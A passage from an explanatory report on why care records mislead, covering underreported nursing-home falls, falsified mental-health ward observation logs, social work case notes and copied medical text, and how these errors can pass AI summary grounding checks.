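| For-profit | 45% | 56% |
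| Nonprofit | 39% | 52% |
| Government-owned | 33% | 38% |
| Lowest published fall rates | Almost two-thirds | 78% |
| Highest published fall rates | About one-third | 43% |

Hospital claims are a good independent source here because a different organisation writes them and has no obvious reason to hide a home's falls. But a hospital may not record what caused an injury, so both studies probably missed some falls.

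One large nonprofit nursing home in New York had 13 of these falls and reported three. It had a five-star rating and a published fall rate of 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%. Families could not have used star ratings to avoid homes that underreport, because five-star homes failed to report 45% of falls and one-star homes 43%.

The link between low published rates and poor reporting could arise even if no home hid falls on purpose. Suppose two homes each have 200 residents, ten of whom have a serious fall. One home reports nine and publishes a rate of 4.5%, while the other reports three and publishes 1.5%. The second home looks safer whether its staff concealed the falls or forgot to fill in the form, and in both cases families cannot rely on the comparison.

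Some evidence counts against deliberate concealment as the main cause. The star rating counts falls only among long-stay residents, yet nursing homes reported those falls more completely, missing 27% among residents who had stayed more than 100 days and 54% among the rest. The home health agencies filled in their forms before CMS had published any fall rates for them, and falls affected neither their stars nor their pay. The agencies may have expected CMS to publish the rates, but staff could also have neglected a question that CMS had introduced only in 2019.

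The ownership pattern fits a commercial motive, but the percentages are not adjusted for other differences between homes. Homes outside rural areas failed to report 48% of falls, compared with 31% for rural homes, and the unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. HHS OIG did not investigate why homes failed to report falls.

Homes may also have recorded some of the missing falls as minor. The study counted a fall as unreported unless the form showed a major injury, and a nurse may know that a resident fell but not that the hospital later found a fracture. CMS expects homes to correct the form when they learn more.

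The study checked only the assessment form, so a fall missing from the form may still appear in the daily notes or the accident book. A grounding check therefore has to search all three.

CMS agreed with both of HHS OIG's recommendations for improving the data, but HHS OIG still lists them as unimplemented. In November 2025, CMS published specifications for a new fall measure that uses claims as well as forms, according to HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026). CMS also plans to audit some answers on the forms against homes' own medical records. Such an audit can find a fall that staff noted in the medical record but left off the form, but it cannot find a fall that staff never recorded.

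### Observation logs and ward cameras

Some of the clearest evidence of false entries comes from British mental health wards, where cameras have filmed what staff did. Staff look in on each patient at set intervals, often every hour or every 15 minutes, and sign a log. If a patient dies, a coroner can compare the log with the footage and question the people who signed it.

In May 2022, a support worker in Manchester wrote that he had seen Cerys Lupton-Jones, a 22-year-old patient, at 3 p.m. "along the corridor, looking flat-faced". According to the BBC's *Staff skipped checks and said a vulnerable young woman was safe*, CCTV showed that at 2:54 she had entered the toilet where she fatally harmed herself. The worker admitted at the inquest to falsifying the entry. He said colleagues had shown him how to record 15-minute checks that he had not done at the stated times, and the coroner found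 a culture of falsifying records on the ward.

That entry shows the risk of trusting detail too much. "Looking flat-faced" describes one person's expression, so a reader would reasonably give it more weight than "settled". The worker told the coroner that he remembered seeing Lupton-Jones at 2:57, so he may have remembered a real sighting but got the time wrong. A colleague took over at 3 p.m. without a spoken handover, and the log gave her no reason to look for Lupton-Jones before the next check was due.

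The coroner Saba Naqshbandi (2024) describes a plainer case of deliberate falsification in *Mahamoud Ali*. At about 5:40 p.m., a nurse on a London ward noticed that nobody had filled in Ali's checks for 5:00, 5:15 and 5:30. The nurse recorded him as asleep at all three times without doing the checks, and later described this at the inquest. At around 6 p.m., staff found Ali unresponsive on the floor.

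A carer who does every check but signs for them all at the end of the shift leaves true entries with approximate times, which can look the same in the record as invented ones. The BBC's *Health workers falsified checks of man found dead* reports on a Coventry ward where staff missed a patient's 15-minute checks for three hours and filled in the forms afterwards. One worker said that other patients had distracted him while he was the only staff member on the floor, and that a senior nurse had told him to fill in the forms later. The nurse denied this, and the ward's matron said staffing had been adequate.

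In another London case, a worker made real checks but recorded false times. *Najib Naagi* (Hassell, 2026) reports that she was supposed to look in on Naagi every hour and recorded checks at 4:30, 5:30 and 6:30 a.m., but cameras showed her looking in at 4:48, 6:18 and 6:36. She repeated the recorded times in a written statement and in court, and only admitted they were wrong when the coroner pressed her. Naagi died of natural causes.

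The trust that ran the hospital argued through its solicitor that the number of checks was right. Hassell rejected this. Timing matters because hourly checks limit how long a patient can be in trouble before anyone notices, and the actual gap was 90 minutes. The trust has since admitted that the recorded times were wrong, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS Trust admits inaccurate patient records after coroner's criticism*.

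Other investigators found false entries in the same way. After a patient died at Northgate Hospital in Great Yarmouth, police compared the observation log with CCTV and found that the footage did not support 19 signed checks from one night, Patient Safety Learning reports. The inquest heard that staff sometimes filled in records days late, and the trust dismissed three people, according to the Great Yarmouth Mercury. Electronic logs can also contain false entries. The law firm Ison Harrison describes a case in which CCTV showed staff marking checks as complete on an iPad while nowhere near the patient. The iPad's timestamp would show when someone tapped the screen but not where they were.

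These cases cannot show how common false entries are, because they come from investigations of deaths, often on wards with cameras. But they suggest that false entries can continue after managers know about them. Naqshbandi heard that the trust responsible for Ali's ward had since had 11 fatal incidents in which staff may have recorded checks they had not done. The trust told staff in October 2023 that falsification had increased despite a year of work on observations, although closer scrutiny could also explain the increase.

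A year after Naqshbandi's report, the coroner Ian Potter (2025) wrote in *2025-0507* that the same trust's audits of its records gave "little, if any, reassurance". According to Patient Safety Learning's *Coroner warns of risk of future deaths at mental health unit*, another coroner's report on the trust, about a killing in 2023, described staff falsifying records "in the safe knowledge" that colleagues would not report it. *Inquest into the death of Harold Edwards (a pseudonym)* (Truscott, 2019) also lists falsified observation charts among the issues in an Australian hospital death.

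Defensive wording is harder to detect because every word may be true. After a fall, a carer who expects questions might write "no apparent injury, resident declined to go to hospital, family informed", choosing each phrase to guard against a possible accusation. "No apparent injury" also protects the carer if an X-ray later shows a fracture, because it means only that the carer saw nothing wrong. An AI summary may shorten this to "uninjured", a medical conclusion the carer had carefully avoided, and a lenient judge model may pass it.

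### Clicking the right boxes

Targets can change a record without anyone lying. *Ambivalent Adventures with Standards* (Wong, 2022), a University of Chicago dissertation, draws on 16 months of observation at a large, federally funded healthcare organisation in the American Midwest. One of its headings comes from the saying "If it wasn't documented, it didn't happen". Staff at the organisation audited electronic records and devised schemes to get front-line workers to click boxes for a quality measure on depression. They also reworked records of cervical cancer screening to fit a standard form, and carried out a mock inspection of the clinics with a checklist.

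In a hypothetical clinic, doctors ask 150 of 200 patients about depression but click the box for only 90, so the clinic scores 45%. After a month-long campaign of reminders, they click it for all 150 and the score rises to 75%, although no patient has received different care. If the doctors also click the box for 30 patients they did not ask, the score reaches 90%.

In the dissertation, Wong asks why professionals work so hard to meet documentation rules that they often find absurd, and does not present them as cheats. Part of the answer is that a box that looks trivial can matter later, because a misplaced or wrongly completed form can affect an organisation's funding or a malpractice claim, and sometimes whether a patient lives.

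### What oversight gets staff to record

That last point is the best defence of inspection, and the fall studies support it. Of the residents who had a serious fall, 98% had risk factors the home had already identified. Most nursing-home residents probably have at least one, so the figure does not show that assessments can predict falls. But a nurse who read the record would usually have found a correct warning.

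Oversight also seems to get forms filed. When home health patients went into hospital after a fall, the required form was missing for 8% of falls in traditional Medicare and 29% in Medicare Advantage. CMS will not pay some traditional Medicare claims unless it can find a matching assessment. This rule does not cover the form used for falls, but HHS OIG suggests that the general attention to assessments may explain the difference. The forms that agencies did file were often inaccurate, because they left out many falls.

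The observation schedule in Manchester gave one worker a reason to invent a sighting at 3 p.m., but it also had a protective effect, because it prompted his colleague to look for Lupton-Jones at 3:15. She searched the ward, unlocked the toilet door four minutes later and raised the alarm.

Most entries on a form can be right even when the form is a poor guide to safety. Suppose a group of homes completes 1,000 assessments, and 30 of them should show a serious fall. If staff miss 43% of these falls and make no other errors, 13 forms are wrong and 987 are right. The homes' published fall rates would be far too low, and a doctor treating one of the 30 residents would have a 43% chance of reading a form that omits the fall.

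### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

A reviewer can use patterns in the record to choose which entries to investigate. None of these patterns proves that an entry is false.

| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Times that exactly match the schedule | The writer copied the timetable | The form has preprinted times, or the writer rounded real ones |
| Many entries saved together | The writer guessed, or filled in checks that nobody did | An emergency or a shared computer delayed the paperwork |
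| Identical wording across people or days | The writer gave the expected answer without looking | A menu or local policy prescribes the phrase, or nothing changed |
| Late edits | Someone altered the account after a death or complaint | New information arrived, or someone corrected a mistake |
| An impossible event | The writer cannot have seen it | The writer chose the wrong date or opened the wrong person's record |

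The kind of entry in the last row is rare but easy for software to detect. The BBC headline *Under-fire NHS trust recorded patient ate breakfast three days after he died* describes an extreme example. Even if the cause is a mix-up, the entry is false for the person whose record contains it.

Exact times are common in records of checks. Suppose a worker aims to check a patient on the half hour and is equally likely to arrive at any minute from five minutes early to five minutes late. The chance of arriving exactly on time is 1 in 11, so the chance of doing so three times in a row is 1 in 1,331. Three exact times in a row therefore almost certainly mean that the worker did not note the real minute, but they don't show whether the worker rounded the times of real checks or invented the checks.

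Reviewers can assess a late edit by comparing the old and new versions and asking whom the change benefits. When a nursing home adds a fracture after hearing from the hospital, as CMS's rules require, the edit deserves some trust because it worsens the home's own fall rate. If ward staff add a missing 3 p.m. check after a patient's death, the change makes the ward look better, so a reviewer should look for video footage of the check before accepting the entry.

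## Case notes in social work

Social workers' home visits are not filmed, so no one can check the case notes against camera footage, as coroners could with the ward logs. Usually the only other witnesses are the family, who may disagree with the worker and with one another about what happened.

A social work agency's case file on a child or family contains the referral that started the case, notes of visits and phone calls, assessments, plans, court papers and decisions. Much of it consists of relatives' accounts of one another and workers' judgements of whether a parent is honest, a home is safe or a child is in danger. It has few measurements to compare with these accounts and judgements, whereas a medical chart records blood results, weights and doses alongside its opinions.

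*Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules for writing notes at an agency in the American Midwest. After a supervised visit between a parent and child, the worker must record where and how often they meet, the quality of the interaction, the reason for supervision, any concerns, and how receptive the parent is to communicating with the child's carers. A second observer could easily confirm where and how often they meet, but might disagree about the rest.

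The notes go to colleagues, managers, the parents' lawyers, the district attorney's office and the judge. Inspectors may also read the file, and the child may read it decades later. The notes help staff plan the next step and serve as evidence that the agency made reasonable efforts to help the children. According to the agency, staff spent about half their time on documentation.

### Seven days to assess a child

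In the 2000s, local authorities in England and Wales adopted the Integrated Children's System, a national computer system that took social workers through each step of a case and tracked whether they met their deadlines. Staff had one day to decide how to respond to a referral. If they decided on an initial assessment, they had seven days to see the child and complete it. The average English department received about 300 referrals a month.

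David Wastell, Sue White, Karen Broadhurst, Andy Pithouse and colleagues studied how social workers used the system in five local authorities. They spent 280 days observing staff and reading files between 2007 and 2009, and held 12 focus groups and 60 interviews (Broadhurst, Hall and colleagues, 2010, *Risk, Instrumentalism and the Humane Project in Social Work*).

Wastell, White and Broadhurst, in *The Chiasmus of Design*, describe what happened when referrals came in faster than staff could assess them. One team leader had 50 new contacts to clear by the end of the day, which in an eight-hour day leaves less than ten minutes for each. She said her team was "looking to close cases not open them". Teams developed rules of thumb for closing cases. They routinely treated anonymous referrals as malicious, and they closed cases about children over 13, assuming they must be "quite resilient".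 One site automatically answered the first two reports of domestic violence with a letter to the parents and visited only after the third.

An AI summary of such a file might correctly report "two previous referrals, no further action". A reader could conclude that somebody had looked into the family twice and found little wrong, when staff had only sent two letters. The researchers also found that many open cases had been through several initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before going any further.

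The assessment form caused other problems. It ran to about ten pages and had more than twenty free-text boxes on subjects such as the child's "self-care skills". At all five sites, staff had taken to completing the front and back pages and skipping the middle, which contained the questions about the child. The system required a separate record for each child in a family, so one worker wrote a single account in the plural ("the children presented") and used it for all of them. Busy teams sometimes asked students to write up cases they knew nothing about.

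One of the form's questions was "has the child been seen?" A manager pointed out to a social worker that this did not mean "have *you* seen the child?" The worker could answer yes and explain elsewhere on the form that a teacher had seen the child. A grounding check that retrieves only the "yes" will probably pass the statement that a social worker saw the child, although a careful reader of the whole form would not be misled.

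The software locked entries after 24 hours, and staff then needed special permission to correct them. Such a lock makes it harder to add a missing check to the record after a death, but it also preserves honest mistakes. Workers might ask permission to move a note out of the wrong child's file, but they rarely bothered when a sentence was just confusing.

Wastell and colleagues call their own tone "designedly polemical". They concentrate on the teams under most pressure and give examples rather than counts, so their research doesn't show how many files contain these faults. Teams with fewer referrals relied less on shortcuts. But staff described the shortcuts openly, so the researchers did not have to infer them from the files. A separate evaluation of four pilot sites, *An exemplary scheme?*, also found "substantial problems" with the system, including in how social workers spent their time.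 Complaints about paperwork extend well beyond this system, and *Social Workers' Experiences of Bureaucracy* brings together 39 qualitative studies on the subject.

### The Munro Review

In June 2010, the British government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review child protection in England. Munro (2011) concluded in her final report, *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, that keeping records to demonstrate compliance had "become too dominant" in social work. She wanted staff to worry less about "doing things right" (following procedures) and more about whether children were getting help. She recommended abolishing the fixed timescales for assessments because they "distort practice". She still wanted staff to act promptly, but throughout the whole process of helping a child and not just in the first assessment.

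Munro's review agrees with the research on the Integrated Children's System but is not independent of it. White belonged to the review's expert reference group, and she and Wastell sat on its subgroup on information technology. Munro had other evidence too, including meetings with 250 children and young people and a survey of the profession that drew about 550 responses.

In English files from this period, a completion date on the seventh day may show only when the assessment was due. Some teams logged an assessment as complete to meet the deadline, then kept the case open while they gathered more information. Wastell and colleagues considered this one of the safer workarounds because the child continued to get attention, but it meant the file gave the wrong end date for the assessment.

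### What American case notes reveal

Saxena and colleagues (2022) analysed 9,719 notes about 310 families, written by a team that helps parents get their children back from foster care. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They then read the notes that best matched each group, gave the group a label such as "managing medication schedules", and checked the labels with caseworkers.

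The notes showed much work that was not in job descriptions and that the lead researcher's earlier fieldwork at the agency had missed. Staff arranged medical consent, kept track of children's medicines, drove children to visits and accompanied parents to court. Their time was limited because, under a 1997 federal law, a state must generally move to end parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the past 22 months in foster care. Weeks of unanswered calls about a visit count toward those 15 months.

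The same study shows how a literal reading of notes can go wrong. The researchers used a list of verbs to score how much power each person had over the others. In a sentence such as "the mother refused to speak with the worker", the mother scores high and the worker low, even though refusing may harm her chances of getting her child back. By this measure, agency staff had the least power in one-to-one comparisons, and foster children had more power than any of the adults. Saxena and colleagues warn that the method picks up everyday interactions but not the deeper structure of power, and that judges and district attorneys make the critical decisions.

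Their follow-up, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, covers 12,391 notes about 462 families. The notes come from the same kind of team and start at the same date, so the two datasets almost certainly overlap and the second study is not an independent test of the first. This time the researchers looked for factors that raise or lower the risk to a child, and they advise against feeding case notes to software that predicts abuse. They give five reasons:

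- Investigators who have just met a family record first impressions and suspected risks, while staff who work with the family for months know much more.
- Some workers describe a child's mood and behaviour in detail, and others write only the essentials.
- Inexperienced workers may leave out their own mistakes.
- Turning notes into data strips away the context that explains them.
- A worker may mention a problem because it was notable that day, not because it is a lasting danger.

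One mother told her worker that she suspected a rodent infestation in her home and that the landlord was slow to act. The worker called the landlord for her, but then carried out a home safety assessment, which put the problem permanently on the family's record. If a parent had the same problem but didn't mention it, their file would have shown fewer concerns.

People can easily read more into a case note than it contains, as Saxena and colleagues did with one note. They write that a case manager put her own comfort first when she refused to let two parents visit their child together. The note does record that she "didn't feel comfortable" with joint visits, but it also records that she considered them inappropriate because of the father's mental health and a history of domestic violence. She may have been protecting the mother, and the note doesn't contain enough information to tell which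 reading is right.

In 2022, the researchers called case notes a more credible source than other administrative data. This need not conflict with their later warnings, because the notes can be good evidence of what staff spent their time on but poor evidence of how dangerous a home was. In both studies, the researchers also acknowledge that the notes contain only the workers' side.

### When the child reads the file

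MIRRA, a two-year project led by University College London with the Care Leavers' Association, studied what happens when people who grew up in care read their files as adults. *Recordkeeping and the life long memory and identity needs* presents its findings from interviews and focus groups. Many of these people lack the photographs and family stories that would fill gaps in their memories, so they turn to what social workers wrote about them. People in England make thousands of requests to see their care files each year.

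Care leavers seeking their childhood records can have questions as basic as "Why was I taken into care?" or "Where did I live?", according to The Conversation's *Care leavers trying to access childhood records is distressing and dehumanising*. Often the organisation cannot find the file. When it can, staff have often blacked out information about other people, including the names of parents, siblings and carers.

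Suppose a woman of 40 receives such a copy and asks an AI system to summarise it. The summary gives the date of each move and the legal order behind it, and every statement passes a grounding check, but the people she lived with are missing. If she adds to the summary that her brother was with her in the first foster home, the check will return Not Addressed, even though the original file may name him on the first page.

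Interviews with care leavers cannot show how often files are wrong, and people who were small children at the time may have no memories to check the file against. But the recording shortcuts described in the English research give care leavers reason to read their files with caution. If a worker wrote one description for three siblings, each may later read it as an account of their own childhood. Elizabeth Shepherd, who led MIRRA, told Community Care that records should "put the experiences of the child at the heart of them", starting with what staff choose to write down.

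### "Mother failed to engage"

In an invented case, Ms Reed's son is in foster care and a court will soon review his placement. His file contains three relevant entries:

- **4 March, support worker:** "Called Ms Reed twice to arrange visit, left messages. Not engaging."
- **18 March, case manager:** "Ms Reed did not attend supervised visit. Failed to engage."
- **2 April, new case manager:** "Mother has failed to engage since early March."

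An AI summary for the hearing includes the claim "mother failed to engage". The grounding check finds all three entries and marks the claim as supported. But the claim could refer to very different events. The possibilities below are adapted from cases in the two American studies.

| What may have happened | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|
| She missed the visit to look at a flat, because she needs stable housing to get her son back | The landlord or letting agent |
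| She asked for therapy and is still waiting for the provider to call back | The provider's waiting list |
| She had been drinking, felt ashamed and avoided the worker | Ms Reed, if she trusts the person asking |
| Her classes, visits and appointments clashed with a full-time job | Her work rota and the agency's calendar |
| A worker told her family not to speak Spanish without an interpreter, and she stopped coming | Her relatives, and the agency's interpreter bookings |
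| She refuses to deal with the agency at all | Ms Reed or her lawyer |

In the first case, she is doing what the court wants. In the second, the provider is responsible for the delay. Only in the last is she plainly refusing, and she may still have a reason the court would want to hear.

Three entries are stronger evidence than one if the writers reached their views separately. Suppose workers write "failed to engage" about 90% of parents who are refusing help and 60% of parents who are staying away for some other reason. A reader who first considers the two explanations equally likely should put the chance of refusal at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, after one such entry. Three separate judgements would raise it to 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.6³), or 77%. If the second and third writers copied the first one's wording, the chance stays at 60%, but the grounding check returns "supported" in both cases.

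### Seen, said, judged and decided

Staff who write "failed to engage" are making a judgement about who was at fault, although the phrase sounds like an observation. They observed only that the person didn't answer the phone or come to an appointment. It helps to sort the claims in a case file into four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the file can establish |
|---|---|---|
| What a worker saw | "Ms Reed was not at the family centre at 3 p.m." | That the worker reported this |
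| What someone said | "Ms Reed said she was viewing a flat" | That the worker attributed this statement to her |
| What a worker judged | "Ms Reed is not motivated" | Who held this view, and when |
| What the agency decided | "We will recommend that he stays in foster care" | Usually, the decision itself |

A file is much better evidence of decisions than of events. An agency makes a decision partly by writing it down, so the entry is often part of the decision itself. But whether Ms Reed was absent from the family centre doesn't depend on what anyone recorded, and the worker could have recorded her as absent after going to the wrong room. Entries about decisions can also mislead. The English teams logged assessments as complete while still working on them, and a note that an agency has "decided" to return a child may describe only a recommendation to a court.

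Claims often change kind as people and software process them. When someone answers "yes" to "has the child been seen?" on a form because of a phone call to a school, a teacher's statement looks like a social worker's observation. A grounding check can cause the same problem when it splits text into atomic claims. The note about rodents recorded that the mother "thinks that there is a rodent infestation". If the software shortens this to "there is a rodent infestation", a judge model that treats every entry as true may pass her suspicion as a fact about the home.

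A reader also can't easily recover what people said from a note. Unless an AI scribe or another device recorded the conversation, the note contains the worker's paraphrase, perhaps of an interpreter's translation. Ms Reed can dispute the paraphrase only if someone shows it to her.

### Judgement as evidence

Social workers could object that this puts too little trust in their judgement. A worker who has visited a family every week for a year may sense that a child is frightened long before there is an injury to record. Broadhurst and colleagues argue that this is real expertise, which people learn on the job and standard forms leave out. One student social worker on a team for disabled children found that the assessment form's questions about "parenting capacity" made little sense to the families. The form seemed to him designed for child protection cases, so he gradually moved away from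 it. A reader who trusted only the boxes on the form would have missed much of what he knew. Munro also wanted social workers to have more room for professional judgement, and courts rely on that judgement when they decide where a child should live.

A judgement can indeed be evidence, and sometimes the best available. But a court does not have to accept the words "failed to engage" without question. Ms Reed's lawyer can ask the case manager what she saw, whether she offered another time and whether she knew about the flat. A reader of the AI summary gets the judgement without any of those answers.

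Expertise also varies. The rule that older children are resilient and the habit of treating anonymous callers as malicious were professional judgements too, and well-meaning but very busy staff had little time to question them. A family friend who asked to remain anonymous had made two referrals about Victoria Climbié, whose death in London in 2000 led to a public inquiry. Broadhurst and colleagues acknowledge that informal reasoning can be mistaken. They aimed to describe how social workers think, not to measure how often social workers are right.

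The weight a judgement deserves depends on what its author knew. If the first case manager had met Ms Reed every week since the autumn, her view on 18 March deserves considerable weight, even without her reasons. The new case manager may never have met Ms Reed. If she based her entry of 2 April only on the file, it adds nothing to the other two.

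## Copied and template text under time pressure

The new case manager who repeated an earlier judgement of Ms Reed still had to write a sentence, whereas a hospital doctor can copy a whole page with one click. Much of the text in a modern medical record is copied or comes from a template.

### How a note gets written in a hurry

Hospital doctors usually write a new note about each patient every day, even if little has changed. To save time, a doctor can start with yesterday's note and edit the parts that are out of date. Any text the doctor leaves unchanged is copied-forward text.

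Template text comes from the software. A physical examination template often has normal findings already filled in, and the doctor has to change the entries for anything abnormal. Doctors can also store their own phrases, so that typing a few characters inserts "lungs clear, no wheeze" or a full discussion of a procedure's risks.

If a doctor skips the ear exam, a blank form will have a gap, but a template pre-filled with normal findings will contain a false entry unless the doctor does the extra work of correcting it. *Let's Be Honest*, a review of malpractice cases, names such templates as a common source of inaccurate notes.

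Delay makes copying and templates more tempting. *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes* reports that when hospital doctors worked as usual, the typical note became available to colleagues 190 minutes after the doctor had seen the patient, and the slowest took 19 hours. Clinic notes can take longer. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology* reports that doctors working without a scribe finished 34.2% of notes the same day and 80.8% within a week. A doctor writing up a visit days later may remember the main problem and fill in the rest from a template.

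Nurses take similar shortcuts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, interviewed 12 nurses at a Chinese hospital. One described colleagues who copied their patients' assessment forms before doing the round, then went back to make changes. Another said that when staff were very busy and a patient seemed fine, they filled in an hourly reading based on the readings from other hours. A third took over a patient whose feeding or drainage tube was in the right nostril, although nurses had recorded it as being in the left for nearly half a month.

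### How much of the record is repeated

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) reports the largest count of repeated text. It covers all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program marked every run of ten consecutive words that had already appeared in that patient's notes. The marked runs contained 50.1% of all words, and 45.9% of the repeated text came from a different author.

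The share of repeated text in four common types of note rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the collection starts in January 2015 and notes from that spring had few earlier notes to match. The method misses paraphrases, so the true share of repeated text is probably higher, although some matches between authors may come from shared templates.

Other studies have used different definitions. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) compared each clinic note with the patient's previous one. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used the record system's log, which classifies every character as pasted, inserted by a template or entered directly. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon,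 Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) and *CARE* (2026) measured repetition in records intended as input for language models.

| Study | Text examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and colleagues | Nearly 3 million clinic notes | Text identical to the patient's last note | 47.9% in 2009, 58.8% in 2018 |
| Grattan and colleagues | Intensive care notes by doctors in training, 2017–22 | Pasted characters | 50%, plus 34% from templates |
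| Cahoon and colleagues | All notes on 1,000 patients | Template text and repeats of at least 50 characters | 47.3% |
| *CARE* | 500 hospital admissions | Sentences that nearly match an earlier one from the same admission | 19.9% |

The doctors in Grattan's study entered only 16% of their notes directly. On days when they had more notes to write, the template share rose and the directly entered share fell, though both correlations were weak. In 18 of the 173 notes that a reviewer analysed by hand, the entire physical examination came from another author's note.

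Cahoon and colleagues built a tool that deletes template text and keeps only the first instance of each copied passage. It removed 24% of the text in the records of a group of liver transplant patients and 31% in those of a group of women giving birth. A language model then extracted facts from the shortened records about as accurately as from the full ones.

### A wrong diagnosis with ten supporting entries

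In *Sloppy and Paste*, Hirschtick (2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His record listed a history of "PE", a common abbreviation for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The doctor ordered a scan to look for another clot, but the man said he had never had a clot. The doctor traced the entry to a note from nearly ten years earlier, in which "PE" stood for "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted the letters under past medical history, and they were then copied into later notes.

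Hirschtick does not give the number of notes. Suppose staff copied the mistake into nine later notes and a doctor corrected it in the tenth.

| Entry | Wording | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "PMH: hypertension, diabetes, PE" | Letters pasted in the wrong place |
| Copies 1 to 3 | The same line | The note before |
| Copy 4 | "History of pulmonary embolism" | A doctor spells out the abbreviation |
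| Copies 5 to 8 | "History of pulmonary embolism" | The note before |
| Copy 9 | "Previous clot on the lung" | A nurse rewords copy 8 |
| Correction | "Patient has never had a pulmonary embolism" | The patient |

An AI system drafts a summary that includes "history of pulmonary embolism". If the grounding check retrieves five entries, copies 4 to 8 can fill all five places because they match the claim word for word. The judge model then never receives the correction and returns "supported". A search that retrieves more entries, such as VeriFact's with its limit of 50, would probably also find the correction, but alongside ten entries that contradict it. The next doctor may also start a new note from copy 9 and bring the error back. Hirschtick had the same fear about the real patient, writing that "the popular vote may carry the day".

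That man was not harmed. PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a worse case, in which repeated text hid a new symptom. A 38-year-old man was in hospital after a motorcycle crash. On days 5 to 10, the surgical team's notes repeated the same examination text, filled in automatically from earlier notes, including the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 9, a nurse recorded that he could not move his legs. A scan on day 13 found a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord, and six months later he was still almost completely paralysed below the base of his neck.

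A check on the claim that the patient was moving all his limbs would have found six supporting notes by doctors, but it is possible that none of them recorded a new examination. The doctors may also never have opened the nurse's note. PSNet cites research using access logs, which found that senior doctors and doctors in training viewed fewer than 20% of nurses' notes.

### What a copy is worth as evidence

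Odds give a way to calculate the value of repeated entries. Suppose that 10% of patients like the man with chest pain have had a pulmonary embolism, odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that staff who ask for themselves record one for 80% of patients who have had it and 20% of those who have not. Each such entry is four times as likely when the diagnosis is true, so it multiplies the odds by 4. With *k* independent entries, the odds are 4ᵏ to 9.

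| Independent entries | Odds | Probability of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

Five copies of one entry leave the probability at 31%, but a reader who takes them for five inquiries will be 99% sure.

The mistake also makes the reader ignore corrections. Suppose that 5% of patients who have had a clot would deny it, compared with 95% of those who have not. The man's denial divides the odds that he has had a clot by 19. For a reader who counts only the one real inquiry, the probability falls from 31% to about 2%. A reader who counts the original and its nine copies as ten inquiries is still 99.98% sure of the clot after hearing the denial.

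A copied diagnosis can add some evidence, because a careful doctor may check it before keeping it. If each doctor who copies the diagnosis would remove it 20% of the time when it is false and never when it is true, each surviving copy multiplies the odds that it is true by 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the doctors check independently, one original and four such copies give a probability of 52%, compared with 64% from asking the patient afresh once.

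Some language models, like the overconfident reader, treat copies of a claim as further evidence for it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four judge models news reports containing false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when given one report and 90% when given three identical reprints from different outlets. For the even smaller Llama 3.2, the figures were 6% and 71%. A note explaining that all the reprints came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model.

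Identical reprints did not significantly sway Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. It accepted 64% of the false claims when given a single report, but none when given three reports with the note that they were really one. It also rejected every true claim about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one.

These models are small or no longer current, and the reports were news, so the rates should not be applied to a clinical product. Repetition also matters less for some tasks. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found that extra copies and paraphrases of a document did not significantly improve models' answers, whereas documents of different genres did. But the documents all supported the right answer, so the models only had to find a fact, not judge whether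 it was true. A buyer can test a product by adding copies of a false entry to a test record and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, changing the instructions may not be enough to fix the problem. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that asking models to consider credibility and repetition weakened their bias towards repeated claims, but in some models did not remove it.

### Tracing entries to a common origin

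To use the odds calculation on a real chart, someone has to estimate how many separate origins the entries have. Four clues help with this estimate, though each can be misleading.

| Clue | Points to one origin | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Long passages match, including typing errors | Two nurses each examine the patient and click the same phrase |
| Author | One person wrote both entries, or the second writer opened the first entry | Two people who never read each other's notes heard the same handover |
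| Time | No visit, test or conversation took place between the entries | A visit took place, but nobody asked the question again |
| Note type | The entry is in a daily progress note or discharge summary, which often reuse earlier text | The writer added a new observation to the old text |

A common measure of overlap divides the number of distinct words two sentences share by the number of distinct words across both. "History of hypertension, diabetes and pulmonary embolism" has seven words. A later version that adds "gout" has eight, seven of them shared, so the overlap is 7/8, or 0.88. *CARE* counted sentences as near-duplicates at 0.8 or above. "Previous clot on the lung, diabetic, hypertensive" gives the same history as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so their overlap is zero.

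Record systems can supply better evidence of copying than the wording does. Cahoon and colleagues used data from Epic, a widely used record system, that link a note to the templates and earlier notes its author drew on. The links do not show which passages came from which source, so their tool compares the texts and ignores matches shorter than 50 characters. It would miss "History of pulmonary embolism", which has 29 characters, unless the phrase was pasted as part of a longer passage. The links can also be missing for notes that staff wrote outside Epic or copied from another hospital.

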